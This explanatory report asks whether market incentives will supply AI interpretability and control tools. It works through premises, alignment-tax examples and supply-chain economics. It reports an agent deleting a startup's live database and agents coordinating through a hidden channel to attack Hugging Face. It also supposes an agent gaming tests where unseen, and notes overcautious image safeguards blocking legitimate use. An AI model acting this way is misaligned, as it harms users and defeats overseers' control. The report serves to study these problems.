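# Whether commercial incentives alone will produce AI interpretability and control tools

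## What the claim says

Interpretability tools help people find out how an AI system reaches its outputs, and control tools help them limit the damage it can do. Companies that build or use AI have business reasons to want both, because a system that does what customers ask earns more, and one that misbehaves leads to lost sales, repair bills and sometimes court damages. Some people conclude that the market will supply these tools on its own, and that researchers who build them because they worry about severe harm from AI are doing work companies would do anyway. Others think commercial incentives discourage this work. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders told the news outlet Axios that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

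On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car rental firms. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Jacobs (2026) explains in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that nothing stopped it because Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation and the agent's access token worked on live data as well as test data. The backups were on the same volume,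 and the newest usable copy was three months old.

A company in that position knows what to buy next: access tokens that work only in the test environment, a confirmation step before any destructive command, backups stored somewhere else, and perhaps a monitor that reads the agent's commands and stops the harmful ones. It also knows roughly how much it lost by not having them. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation similar to the PocketOS case, this time against Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

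But suppose the same agent also has a fault that appears when a programming task is too hard. It writes code that passes the tests without doing the job, but only where nobody is likely to read the code. PocketOS might use the agent for a year without noticing, and would have no reason to pay for a tool that detects the fault. A hidden failure is a fault like this, which buyers and users do not notice in ordinary use. Developers miss such faults too, despite having far better access than any customer. *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how OpenAI cut off odd traffic among its test agents in June 2026 without working out what it was. In July the agents found another channel and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

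### Interpretability, explainability, control and alignment

Interpretability means methods for finding out what a model represents and why it gives an output by examining its internal computations. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until its outputs are good, but nothing records what each number does. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the model's behavior by what parts of the network do. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can watch an internal feature for "Dallas" activate one for "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers can also amplify a feature, and when they did this with one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Anthropic had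 found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more.

Explainability is the older and wider practice of giving reasons for a model's output, often without examining the model's internals. Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, told Lawfare that interpretability is an almost step-by-step account of the process, while an explanation has to make sense to the person who wants it. A bank can explain a refusal by telling an applicant that her debts were too high for her income, and it can find that reason by changing the inputs and watching the output. When PocketOS founder Jer Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking. That explanation is another output of the same model, and it cannot by itself establish that the computation ran that way.

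Control tools are monitoring, permissions, containment and review that limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is not trying to do what its operators intend. An access token that cannot delete live data is a control tool, since it works whatever the model tries to do. Alignment means making the system try to do what its developers or users intend, for instance by training it to ask before it deletes anything. Written instructions to a model count as alignment because they work only if the model follows them. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes from the PocketOS incident that security rules in a prompt are not enforceable, so the limits have to be built into the infrastructure.

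Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda that participants from 13 countries discussed, defines control more broadly, as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. Its definition of alignment covers behaviour, goals and values, though it notes that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. This emphasis matters for the rest of the report because customers can directly observe a system's behaviour but not its goals. While a monitor is running, an agent that leaves files alone because it is trying to help looks the same as one that leaves them alone only because it is being monitored.

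### Who pays when a system fails

The argument involves two kinds of company. A provider, such as Anthropic, trains a model and sells access to it. A deployer builds the model into a product, as Cursor does, or uses it in its business, as PocketOS does.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who made the decision. For example, some rental firms could find no records for people arriving to collect their cars, though neither the firms nor the drivers had chosen how Railway stores its backups. An internalised cost falls on the company that could have prevented the harm, through lost sales, repairs, fines or damages. Crane spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, and that cost fell on PocketOS, which had let the agent work with access to live systems. Railway, Cursor and Anthropic will pay only if customers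 leave them or courts hold them responsible. Crane wrote that his company had contacted lawyers, and a successful claim would move part of the loss to a firm that could have prevented it.

The alignment tax is the extra money, lost speed or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer. It is negative when the safer system is also the better product. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives an example of a negative tax and a positive one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more helpful. Curbing a system's tendency to acquire power and pursue goals relentlessly could carry a large tax, because a system that manages a supply chain, for example, needs to plan and persist. Competition can increase the tax.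 *Companies need to prove their safety measures work*, a Hindustan Times piece of September 2026, notes that models that put safety ahead of reward may lose ground to rivals.

The size of the tax does not by itself determine how much of it a developer will accept. One reason, given in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, is that a developer will spend more on safety as it becomes more powerful if extra capability brings diminishing returns. Redwood adds that this effect is weaker in practice than it sounds because capability advances leak between companies.

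### What "produce" and "commercial incentives" can mean

People who agree that "commercial incentives will produce the tools" may mean different things. The weakest reading is that companies will build *some* tools, which would be odd to deny after PocketOS. A stronger reading is that they will build *enough*, meaning tools that are good enough and widely enough used to catch failures that could do severe harm, including hidden ones. The strongest is that they will build enough *in time*, before anyone deploys systems whose failures would be irreversible.

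"Commercial incentives" is just as flexible a term. It can mean market returns only: revenue, reputation, and the cost to a company of fixing its own failures. It can also include general liability law, the rules on negligence, defective products and broken contracts that apply to everybody, including AI companies. The broadest reading adds rules written for AI, such as a duty to test a model before release.

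Delaney and colleagues sort company incentives into reputation, regulation and usefulness, and they discuss legal liability under regulation. This grouping is sensible for predicting what companies will research, but too coarse for judging whether commercial incentives alone are enough, because someone has to write a rule for AI and persuade a legislature to pass it. If those people were worried about severe harm, the resulting tools exist partly because of a safety motive, even when the engineers who build them have none.

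### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. **Control pays.** A company earns more from an AI system that it can understand and direct. The Singapore Consensus calls reliability and security concerns leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents, which is roughly what this premise predicts.
2. **Those who decide bear the costs of failure.** Whoever sets the budget for these tools loses money when the tools are missing. Externalities weaken this premise. So does a company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages for a harm and therefore not fully deterred by the threat of them.
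3. **What buyers demand is what catches the dangerous failures.** A tool that blocks file deletions might do nothing about an agent that games its tests.
4. **The tools arrive before they are needed.** In 2025 Amodei was willing to bet on interpretability becoming a reliable diagnostic within five to ten years, and thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might come as soon as 2026 or 2027.
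5. **People without a safety motive can and will build them.** This covers skill and persistence as well as pay, since some of the research had to run for years before anyone could sell it.

| What companies are said to produce | Premises needed | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Some tools | 1, and 5 for at least some tools | Only safety-focused researchers ever build such tools |
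| Enough tools | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Companies buy protection against deletions and none against deception |
| Enough tools in time | All five | The tools work, but arrive years after the systems that need them |

Adding law to the incentives makes some of these premises easier to satisfy but doesn't change the list. Liability law mainly helps with premise 2, by making the company that could have prevented the harm pay for it. Rules written for AI can do the same. They can also help with premise 3, by requiring companies to buy tests that no customer asks for, and with premise 4, by delaying a release until the tests exist. So someone who doubts premise 3 when market returns are the only incentive might accept it under a good statute.

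Most of this detail is unnecessary if safety and capability are inseparable, as Decker argues in *AI Alignment is the Default*. He holds that alignment research is capabilities research, and that an aligned AI is a capable one. He compares it to aviation, where engineers have no grand theory of crashes but fix metal fatigue, then the next problem, and also test and monitor aircraft before any crash occurs. If he is right, premise 3 needs little further argument, because every dangerous fault is a product defect and companies already repair product defects.

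In Decker's example, once metal fatigue has brought down an aircraft, "we mandate inspections of engines". A mandate is a rule written for the industry, so the analogy supports the broadest reading of "commercial incentives" but gives little support to a reading limited to market returns. Decker also appeals to motive, remarking that the present leaders in AI are at least reasonably concerned with safety and warning against taking that for granted.

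*Nicholas Decker in Hell* raises another objection to the aircraft analogy, which is that aircraft do not adapt to inspection. A model that is rewarded for success and penalized when caught cheating may learn to avoid getting caught, and each round of repairs then removes only the visible faults. The post also parodies the hope that insurance will keep AI under control by having demons plan to control ever stronger human slaves by making every slave trader insure them. Premiums can punish carelessness only while someone is still able to collect them. The post grants that AI companies seem committed to fixing the specific problem behind the Hugging Face attack, but that is to be expected once a fault becomes public, and it does not show what will happen to faults that are not public.

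### Who counts as a safety-focused researcher

A safety-focused researcher works on these tools chiefly to prevent severe harm from AI, whoever the employer is and whether or not customers ask for the tools. The same company can employ both safety-focused researchers and people with other motives. At Anthropic, for example, an engineer may build a permissions system because clients want one, while a colleague studies deception that no client has complained about.

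Anthropic's early investment in mechanistic interpretability shows why commercial incentives are hard to separate from a company's other motives. A company funded the work, but Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, with some qualification, that it had no commercial value, and he offered it as evidence of the company's commitment to safety. Delaney and colleagues deliberately leave such values out of their analysis. They observe that all three companies they studied were founded partly to reduce large-scale risk, and that rising financial stakes may make the companies more driven by profit.

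People who work on AI safety often had a safety motive before they had the job. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the company leaders who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Motives are still not easy to identify in a given case. Amodei has written that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and that competitors who dislike the prospect should invest more themselves. He has a safety motive and is using commercial pressure to serve it. The practical test is whether a person or team would still do the work if no customer would ever pay for it.

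### What hangs on the answer

Philanthropists, governments and researchers all have to guess what companies will do without them. Delaney and colleagues argue that a funder who ignores companies' own plans may waste money on research that was coming anyway. Looking at papers up to July 2024, they identified three areas likely to move slowly without outside money or effort: small, deliberate demonstrations of misbehaving models, the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and systems that are safe by design, for example through formal proofs.

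If companies will produce enough tools in time for market returns alone, a foundation that funds interpretability mostly replaces corporate money and should fund something else. If the argument holds only with liability law or AI rules, the foundation's money does more good funding people who draft the rules and check compliance. If premise 3 fails, the foundation should fund work on hidden failures and leave problems like file deletion to the vendors. If only premise 4 fails, there is a case for speeding up development of the tools or slowing down development of the AI systems.

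Most current advice to governments assumes that the market falls short in some way. The Singapore Consensus says progress on agent safety helps innovation as much as it protects people, but still calls for more public and private research funding because investment in capabilities keeps outpacing safety work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues for speeding up interpretability partly on national security grounds, a benefit no single customer would pay for.

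Amodei urges academics, especially neuroscientists, to take up interpretability, since much of it doesn't need a huge computing budget. How much a researcher would add by making that career choice depends on whether a company would soon have hired someone else to do the same work, which can differ from one tool to the next.

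## What a company gains from an AI system it can control

Companies pay for interpretability and control tools when they expect to earn or save more than the tools cost. Premise 1 is that companies will often expect this, and even a business that has never thought about severe harm from AI has several reasons to do so.

The most obvious gain is fewer costly errors. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, the company loses the money and an employee has to spend time fixing the mistake. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It reported that, in internal tests, the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023), by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, uses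 these figures to argue that safety work gives a company a competitive advantage.

Control can also attract customers who would otherwise stay away, such as hospitals and banks. A witness told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the main barrier to AI adoption is that people don't trust the systems or understand how they operate. But the witness recommended building narrower tools for particular purposes and testing them properly. A provider can win a hospital's trust this way without learning anything about how a large model works inside.

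Interpretability in particular might save money on debugging. When an agent starts inventing invoice numbers, a developer who can't see inside the model rewrites the prompt, adds training examples and reruns the tests until the problem goes away. A developer who could find the internal cause might finish sooner and have a better idea whether the fix will work in cases the tests don't cover. But this saves money only if looking inside the model is faster than trial and error, which is often cheap.

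Control can also protect a company's reputation. Belfield lists products that went wrong in public. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented academic papers, after three days in November 2022. ChatGPT stayed online and grew to over 100 million users, which Belfield attributes largely to its safety. He admits that it also had a nice interface and a lot of word-of-mouth publicity, so the comparison can't show how much of its success came from safety.

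One of Belfield's cases shows that a company may need little understanding of its AI system to fix a behaviour that hurts its reputation. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and then threatened him. Microsoft limited the number of messages in a conversation, and the chatbot stopped answering questions about itself. Belfield could still only guess at the cause. The embarrassment gave Microsoft a reason to stop the behaviour, and limiting messages cost less than explaining it.

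### What a monitor is worth to its buyer

The saving on human review is the easiest gain to quantify. In an example with invented numbers, a deployer uses an agent to process insurance claims. Without checks, 1% of tasks go wrong, and each failure costs the deployer $500. People can review every task for $4 per task and, for simplicity, are assumed to catch every failure. A monitor would send only the most suspicious 10% of tasks to people, but would let through failures on 0.1% of all tasks.

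| Arrangement | Human review, per task | Failures that get through, per task | Total, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| People review every task | $4.00 | $0 | $4.00 |
| Monitor, people review 10% | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.90 plus the monitor's price |

Compared with full review, the monitor saves $3.60 of people's time per task but adds $0.50 in losses from missed failures, so the deployer would pay up to $3.10 a task for it. At a million tasks a year, that is $3.1 million, which is enough to interest even a vendor with no view on AI risk.

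The monitor's value depends on what the deployer would do without it. If only 0.5% of unchecked tasks went wrong, the expected loss would be $2.50 a task, less than the cost of review. The deployer would then not pay for review, and the monitor would be worth at most $1.60. PocketOS seems to have been closer to this case, since nobody was approving its agent's commands.

The table counts only the deployer's costs, not harm to third parties. Suppose each missed failure also costs people outside the company, such as claimants who go without treatment, $5,000 that they can't recover. Replacing full review with the monitor then costs outsiders $5 a task. The deployer still gains up to $3.10 a task, but everyone combined loses $1.90, before counting what the monitor costs to run. If the deployer had been reviewing nothing, the same monitor would save outsiders $45 a task. Whether a profitable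 monitor makes other people safer therefore depends partly on what it replaces.

The same gap affects how good a monitor the deployer will buy. Halving the rate of missed failures, from 0.1% to 0.05% of tasks, is worth $2.75 per task to everyone combined, but the deployer would pay only $0.25 per task for it.

### Training on human feedback

The best historical evidence for premise 1 is training on human feedback, the safety technique that became the basis of chat products. After its first round of training, a language model is hard to use because it hasn't been trained to be helpful. Developers have people write good answers to a set of prompts and compare the model's own answers. They then train a second model to predict those comparisons and use its scores to train the first. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, guesses that doing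 this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the underlying model. The process took about nine months the first time and about three months later on. InstructGPT did slightly worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation, but most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to models of similar size without this training. In one comparison, people on average preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

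AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research, builds on this history in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). It points out that all the leading AI companies adopted human-feedback training, probably to stay competitive rather than out of fear for humanity. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that alignment training reduced some capabilities in models below about 10 billion parameters but improved larger ones. AE Studio hopes researchers will find more techniques like this, ideally one that removes the risk of extinction and improves performance so much that every developer has to use it. It calls the idea speculative and grants that developers would still face small trade-offs between performance and alignment.

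A reader objected that in human-feedback training, the people who compare answers reward the model for being both helpful and harmless. The reader doubted that rewarding only helpfulness would hurt the model's capabilities, and thought it might improve them. AE Studio replied that the training changes far more than whether a model refuses requests. Both points can be right, because the training as a whole can make a model more useful even if the refusals make it somewhat less so. Leike also allows for this, noting that the preference for InstructGPT doesn't account for content restrictions.

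Leike also gives an example of restrictions that may have driven customers away from OpenAI. Its image generator DALL·E 2 launched with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses, and competitors with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, were more widely adopted. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. Still, the example fits poorly with Belfield's account of ChatGPT, because OpenAI took care with both products. A likely explanation is that customers pay for safety work when it removes behaviour they dislike but leave when it removes something they want.

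Some writers call profitable safety work an "alignment windfall". One definition of a windfall is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to improve its finances within three to twelve months. An AI research assistant that splits a literature review into small steps, each of which a person can check, would qualify if the checking makes it more accurate, because its users pay for accuracy. The short period matters because start-ups plan a few months ahead. They can also pursue only the windfalls they know about, and a company that finds one has a reason to keep it secret. Mechanistic interpretability would not have qualified in its early years, when Amodei could describe Anthropic's investment in it as having no commercial value.

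### Products that sell and also improve safety

Marius Hobbhahn gives the most developed argument that profit and safety can coincide. He leads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In *The case for AGI safety products*, he argues that some products both make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer and turn a profit. He uses AGI to mean systems that could automate AI safety research, for example by running a project that would take a human expert six months. His candidates include tools for testing models, monitoring agents, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and interpreting their internals. He has a stake in the argument being right, since he published it alongside the news that Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation, and Apollo now builds tools to monitor and control coding agents.

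Hobbhahn expects the AI safety market to be large because IT security is about 5 to 10% of the size of the IT market, and AI safety might reach a similar proportion. At that rate, $500 billion of spending on AI would support $25 billion to $50 billion of spending on safety. In a shorter version of the post, he suggests that if AI takes over much of the economy, the market for safety could be a meaningful percentage of the whole economy. That is a much bigger claim, because IT spending is only a small part of the economy. He allows that the share could be far lower if alignment turns out to be easy, or far higher if safety becomes the only thing holding AI back. The comparison with IT security is little help in predicting which failures companies would spend the money on.

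Hobbhahn's argument relies on two kinds of transfer, one of which is from today's AI agents to AGI. He expects AGI to come from a scaled-up version of current methods, so tools built for today's agents should still be useful. He thinks computer security will carry over almost completely, and interpretability methods at least partly. Monitors should carry over because agents will probably keep using code and English to deal with other systems, even if their written reasoning becomes unreadable. He acknowledges that anyone who expects AGI to work quite differently, or who thinks safety requires a theoretical breakthrough, should reject this step.

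Tools built for one problem can also transfer to another. Many companies will pay to stop a model leaking their private data, but very few will pay to find out whether an AI company's internal model is scheming against that company. An interpretability method good enough to prevent leaks might be easy to apply to scheming, and a well-calibrated monitor can be trained to detect new kinds of failure. Sometimes the same measure works for both problems without adaptation. The restricted access token that PocketOS lacked, for example, would stop a malicious agent as well as a careless one.

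Access controls support this argument better than monitors do, because a monitor has to recognise bad behaviour. If a vendor tunes its monitor on thousands of accidental deletions, the monitor may become very good at spotting accidents but no better at spotting an agent that hides its intentions. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most obvious case for a safety product because he expects wide demand and substantial transfer, but he adds that nobody has verified this in practice yet.

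Hobbhahn thinks theoretical research and most governance work should stay out of for-profit companies, and that some useful research could make a little money but never attract investors. He worries most about companies being "pulled sideways". A company might begin by selling safety tests to AI developers, find that they will pay more for capability tests and training environments, and gradually switch to supplying those. Or it might find too few AI developers to sustain it and turn to business customers whose problems have little to do with AGI. At each step, its founders could tell themselves that the extra revenue will pay for safety later. Hobbhahn admits he is personally concerned about reasoning this way.

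He also rejects the conclusion that the market alone will produce these tools. He argues that companies might be willing to buy a safety product and still wait years for someone to offer it. He thinks a purely profit-driven firm would struggle to build good tools without people who already understand the field, and would be slow to prepare for risks that had not yet caused any failures. His argument therefore supports premise 1 for certain products but disputes premises 4 and 5. An investor writing in Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* takes a similar position on behalf of the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, which backs companies building safeguards. The investor proposes making safety profitable, which implies that some of it is not profitable yet.

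### Safety as a condition of deployment

In March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a more ambitious commercial argument. He wrote in *Want to win the AGI race?* that a developer might build AGI and then be unable to deploy it, because nobody will accept a system that experts give a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He expected the press, employees, boards and governments to respond clumsily but intensely, as they did to covid. The company would then need a convincing solution to alignment before it could sell its product. Even if the lack of a solution would block deployment in only half of all plausible futures, he reasoned, alignment would still be extremely valuable.

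Most of the pressure that *Want to win the AGI race?* relies on comes from outside the market. On the forum LessWrong, a critic of the post feared that companies would solve only the problems they needed to solve to make a sale. A defender replied that Aschenbrenner was counting on governments, the media and perhaps industry standards as well as customers. The argument therefore fits the broadest reading of "commercial incentives", and it depends on other people working out that a model is dangerous and managing to stop its release.

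One version of Aschenbrenner's argument relies on customers. He argues that businesses can't use a model throughout the economy if its developer can't ensure that it obeys the law, and that current training depends on human supervision, which gets harder as models produce work too complicated for people to check. This gives a company good reason to want better methods of supervision, but weaker reason to pay for them early enough. In a companion post from 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner counted about 7 people on OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems, out of about 400 staff. If he was right about the value of the work, one of the companies best placed to profit from it was hardly investing. Hobbhahn thinks incentives have changed a lot since late 2024, when researchers began to see early versions of previously theoretical failures, so the 2023 figure is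 a poor guide to the present. It does show that a company can neglect a large commercial opportunity for a while.

Aschenbrenner wonders in a footnote whether companies would keep alignment techniques as trade secrets once the techniques gave them an advantage. Leike thinks developers should share alignment research freely because everyone benefits when AI is better aligned, but sharing a technique becomes harder as it becomes more valuable to its owner.

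Another optimistic view is that market forces and regulation will shape the values of AI systems more than developers' personal values will. Companies that ignore what customers want usually lose out to companies that don't, and commercial pressure has already influenced how models such as GPT-4 behave. On this view, people should worry less about the character of AI executives and more about laws and market structure, though the high cost of training may leave only a few firms competing. The view explicitly assumes that someone has solved the technical problem of alignment. It therefore concerns which values companies would choose if they could install them reliably, and gives no reason to think they will develop the means to do so.

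### From some safety work to the needed safety work

Nearly everything so far supports the claim that some safety work is profitable. To conclude that the needed safety work is also profitable, one would have to show that it is the same work, or at least that a company has to buy both together.

A negative alignment tax on a whole safety programme usually doesn't give a developer a commercial reason to adopt every measure in it. For example, a developer might have ten possible safety measures. Nine of them each add $1 million to profit by making the product more reliable. The tenth costs $2 million and prevents a rare, severe failure that no customer has ever seen. All ten together would add $7 million to profit, so the programme's alignment tax is negative, but the developer earns $9 million by leaving out the tenth. A commenter on AE Studio's post made a similar point, that alignment work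 might make AI more useful on average while the easiest transformative AI to build was still dangerous.

Several kinds of work look like the tenth measure. One is checking for behaviour that appears in rare conditions, which a developer has no need to do if it cares only about how customers normally use a model. Curbing power-seeking, which Delaney and colleagues thought could carry a large tax, is another. In *Selective Generalization*, researchers tried to teach Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a new task while keeping it aligned. Adding a limited set of examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour did not improve its alignment in general. Giving those examples more weight did, but the model then performed worse on the task. Some methods balanced alignment and task performance better than others, but the trade-off remained. With about 8 billion parameters, the model is just within the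 range where Anthropic had found a positive tax in 2022, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

Leike measures the performance tax by the extra computing a more aligned model needs to match a less aligned one. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who buy access to a model through an API can very easily switch to another.

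Protecting a company's name is also different from preventing harm. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Lawfare that teaching models not to say bad words is a watered-down version of the safety problem and often amounts to "brand safety". This work is still useful because some of the methods carry over. But the public embarrassments that Belfield describes gave companies a reason to act after something had gone wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that for harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, developers can't wait to observe the problem before they mitigate it.

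In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advise governments and others acting in the public interest to support specifically the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse, because alignment matters for commerce as well as safety. A grant for alignment in general could easily fund work that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use instead.

A company can sometimes justify the work even when the tax is positive. Leike points out that an AI system doing alignment research inside a company isn't competing for customers, so it can be much less efficient than a commercial product and still be worth running. If the research would normally cost 1% of the budget for developing a new model, a tax of 1,000% raises that to 11%. A company could afford this, but it would be spending an extra 10% of its development budget on work that a rival could skip.

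## How much safety a profit-seeking supply chain buys

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. A safer chatbot lets the agency keep customers it would have lost, but the provider that trained the AI model gains only if it can charge the agency more. Travellers who would have acted on bad advice also benefit, but they don't pay either company for the improvement. Premise 2 requires whoever sets the safety budget to bear the cost of failure, and here each company bears only part of it.

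A company that receives only part of the benefit of safety can still have reason to provide a good deal of it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that scholars of law and economics generally accept that market forces give companies a reason to make products safe. But an unsafe car can injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who chose to ride in it.

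### Why a published tool is partly a public good

Publishing a safety tool spreads its benefits further. Economists call something a public good when one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others and the supplier can't keep anyone out. Suppose ten companies would each gain $3 million from a published interpretability method that costs $10 million to develop. The method is worth $30 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to develop it.

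The method is only partly a public good because its developer can keep it private. The developer could license it to the other nine companies for $2 million each and make a profit. But licenses are hard to sell because buyers want to know how a method works before they pay, and a competent team may be able to rebuild it from that knowledge. A company that would gain $12 million might instead develop the method and keep it secret, leaving the others to go without it or pay for the same research again.

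Companies sometimes give valuable work away. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites an estimate that €1 billion invested in open-source software in the EU in 2018 had an economic impact of €65 billion to €95 billion, much of which presumably went to people other than the investors. According to the report, a company that lets anyone download its AI model can also benefit, because outside developers improve the model for free, it may become an industry standard, and its users are good candidates for jobs. A company could publish a safety tool for the same reasons, though they apply more to tools that thousands of developers want to build on than to tools that a few specialists would use.

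### One provider and many deployers

A provider can avoid part of the public-good problem because its customers already pay it. When it makes its AI model safer, all of them benefit, and it can recover some of the cost through its fees. Tsoy works out how much safety this produces when one provider serves *m* competing deployers and every company maximises its profit. Only the deployers lose money directly from accidents. The companies act in this order:

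1. The provider chooses how much data to use for safety training, *n*.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety data of its own to add, *k*.
4. The deployers choose how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Each company anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the problem from the last step back to the first.

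Using the AI model makes production cheaper but introduces accidents. A deployer's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost that would remain after perfect training, and *b* is the avoidable cost of accidents without any extra safety training. The expression in brackets is the effective amount of safety data. A deployer's own data counts in full because it comes from the deployer's business. The provider's data is more general and counts for less, so it has an exponent ρ between 0 and 1. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows.

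The access fee covers the cost of running the AI model and gives the provider a share φ of the deployer's gain from it, after subtracting accident costs and what the deployer spends on safety data. The share φ represents the provider's bargaining power.

A deployer keeps adding data until the last unit saves only as much as it costs. This gives a target for effective safety data of

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

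where λ is the price of a unit of deployer data and *A* is how much profit a deployer loses when its cost per unit of output rises by one. The deployer counts what the provider has already supplied towards the target and adds only the difference.

Each effective unit from the provider therefore saves every deployer λ, and the provider collects a share φ of those savings through its fees. If the fee is a flat subscription and the deployers are still adding data, the provider chooses

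n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where λ_p is the price of a unit of provider data. To minimise the whole industry's bill for reaching k_m, the provider would have to count all of the savings instead of its own share, which removes φ from the formula.

### The same safety at a higher price

In an example with invented numbers, there are ten deployers, φ and ρ are both one half, β is 1, both kinds of data cost 1 per unit, and *b* times *A* is 36. Each deployer wants √36 = 6 effective units. The provider chooses 6.25 units, which count as √6.25 = 2.5 effective units for each deployer, and each deployer adds the remaining 3.5. The industry as a whole would spend the least if the provider chose 25 units, which count as √25 = 5 effective units.

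| | Provider maximises its profit | Industry minimises the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's data, n | 6.25 | 25 |
| Effective units from the provider | 2.5 | 5 |
| Units each deployer adds | 3.5 | 1 |
| Total effective safety data | 6 | 6 |
| Provider's bill (the first unit is free) | 5.25 | 24 |
| All ten deployers' bill | 35 | 10 |
| Combined bill | 40.25 | 34 |

The first unit is free because it is the safety the AI model has before any extra training. Customers get equally safe products in both columns, so the market's failure here is wasted money.

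Moving from 6.25 units to 25 would cost the provider 18.75 and save the deployers 25. The provider's fees would rise by half of that saving, 12.5, leaving it 6.25 worse off. The deployers would keep the other 12.5, which is enough to cover the provider's loss. But they don't cover it, because they bargain one at a time, after the provider has already spent the money. A joint contract signed before training could solve this, although each deployer would prefer to let the other nine sign it.

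### When deployers add nothing

If the deployers have stopped adding data, a shortfall by the provider makes the products less safe. Deployers may stop because their own data is expensive, or because there are so many of them that the provider finds it profitable to supply more than they would have chosen themselves. In this situation the provider's choice under subscription fees is

n_b = (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

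which depends on the cost of accidents instead of the price of the deployers' data.

Suppose that in the example each unit of deployer data costs 4 instead of 1. The deployers now want only 3 effective units. The provider supplies about 20 units, which count as 4.5 effective units, so the deployers add nothing. A provider that could collect all of the deployers' gain, instead of half, would supply about 32 units, which count as 5.6. Because nobody makes up the difference, accidents cost each deployer 8.0, compared with 6.4 if the provider collected the whole gain.

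Interpretability probably resembles this case more than the previous one. A deployer can collect examples of bad advice and train against them, but if it rents access to a closed model, it can't examine the model's internal computations, so it can't make up for interpretability work the provider didn't do.

### Competition, fines, audits and subsidies

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. This gives each deployer a good reason to invest, but the industry gains nothing when a sale moves from one member to another. If the ten deployers in the example sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), an industry that coordinated its safety spending would stop at about 3.6 effective units instead of 6.

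Competition can also reduce safety. With more deployers, each earns less and has less to invest, though the provider has more customers to charge. Making the products more similar lowers the deployers' safety target at first and raises it only once the products are close substitutes. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that firms buy more fine-tuning data when they compete harder on quality. This applies to safety only if customers treat safety as part of quality.

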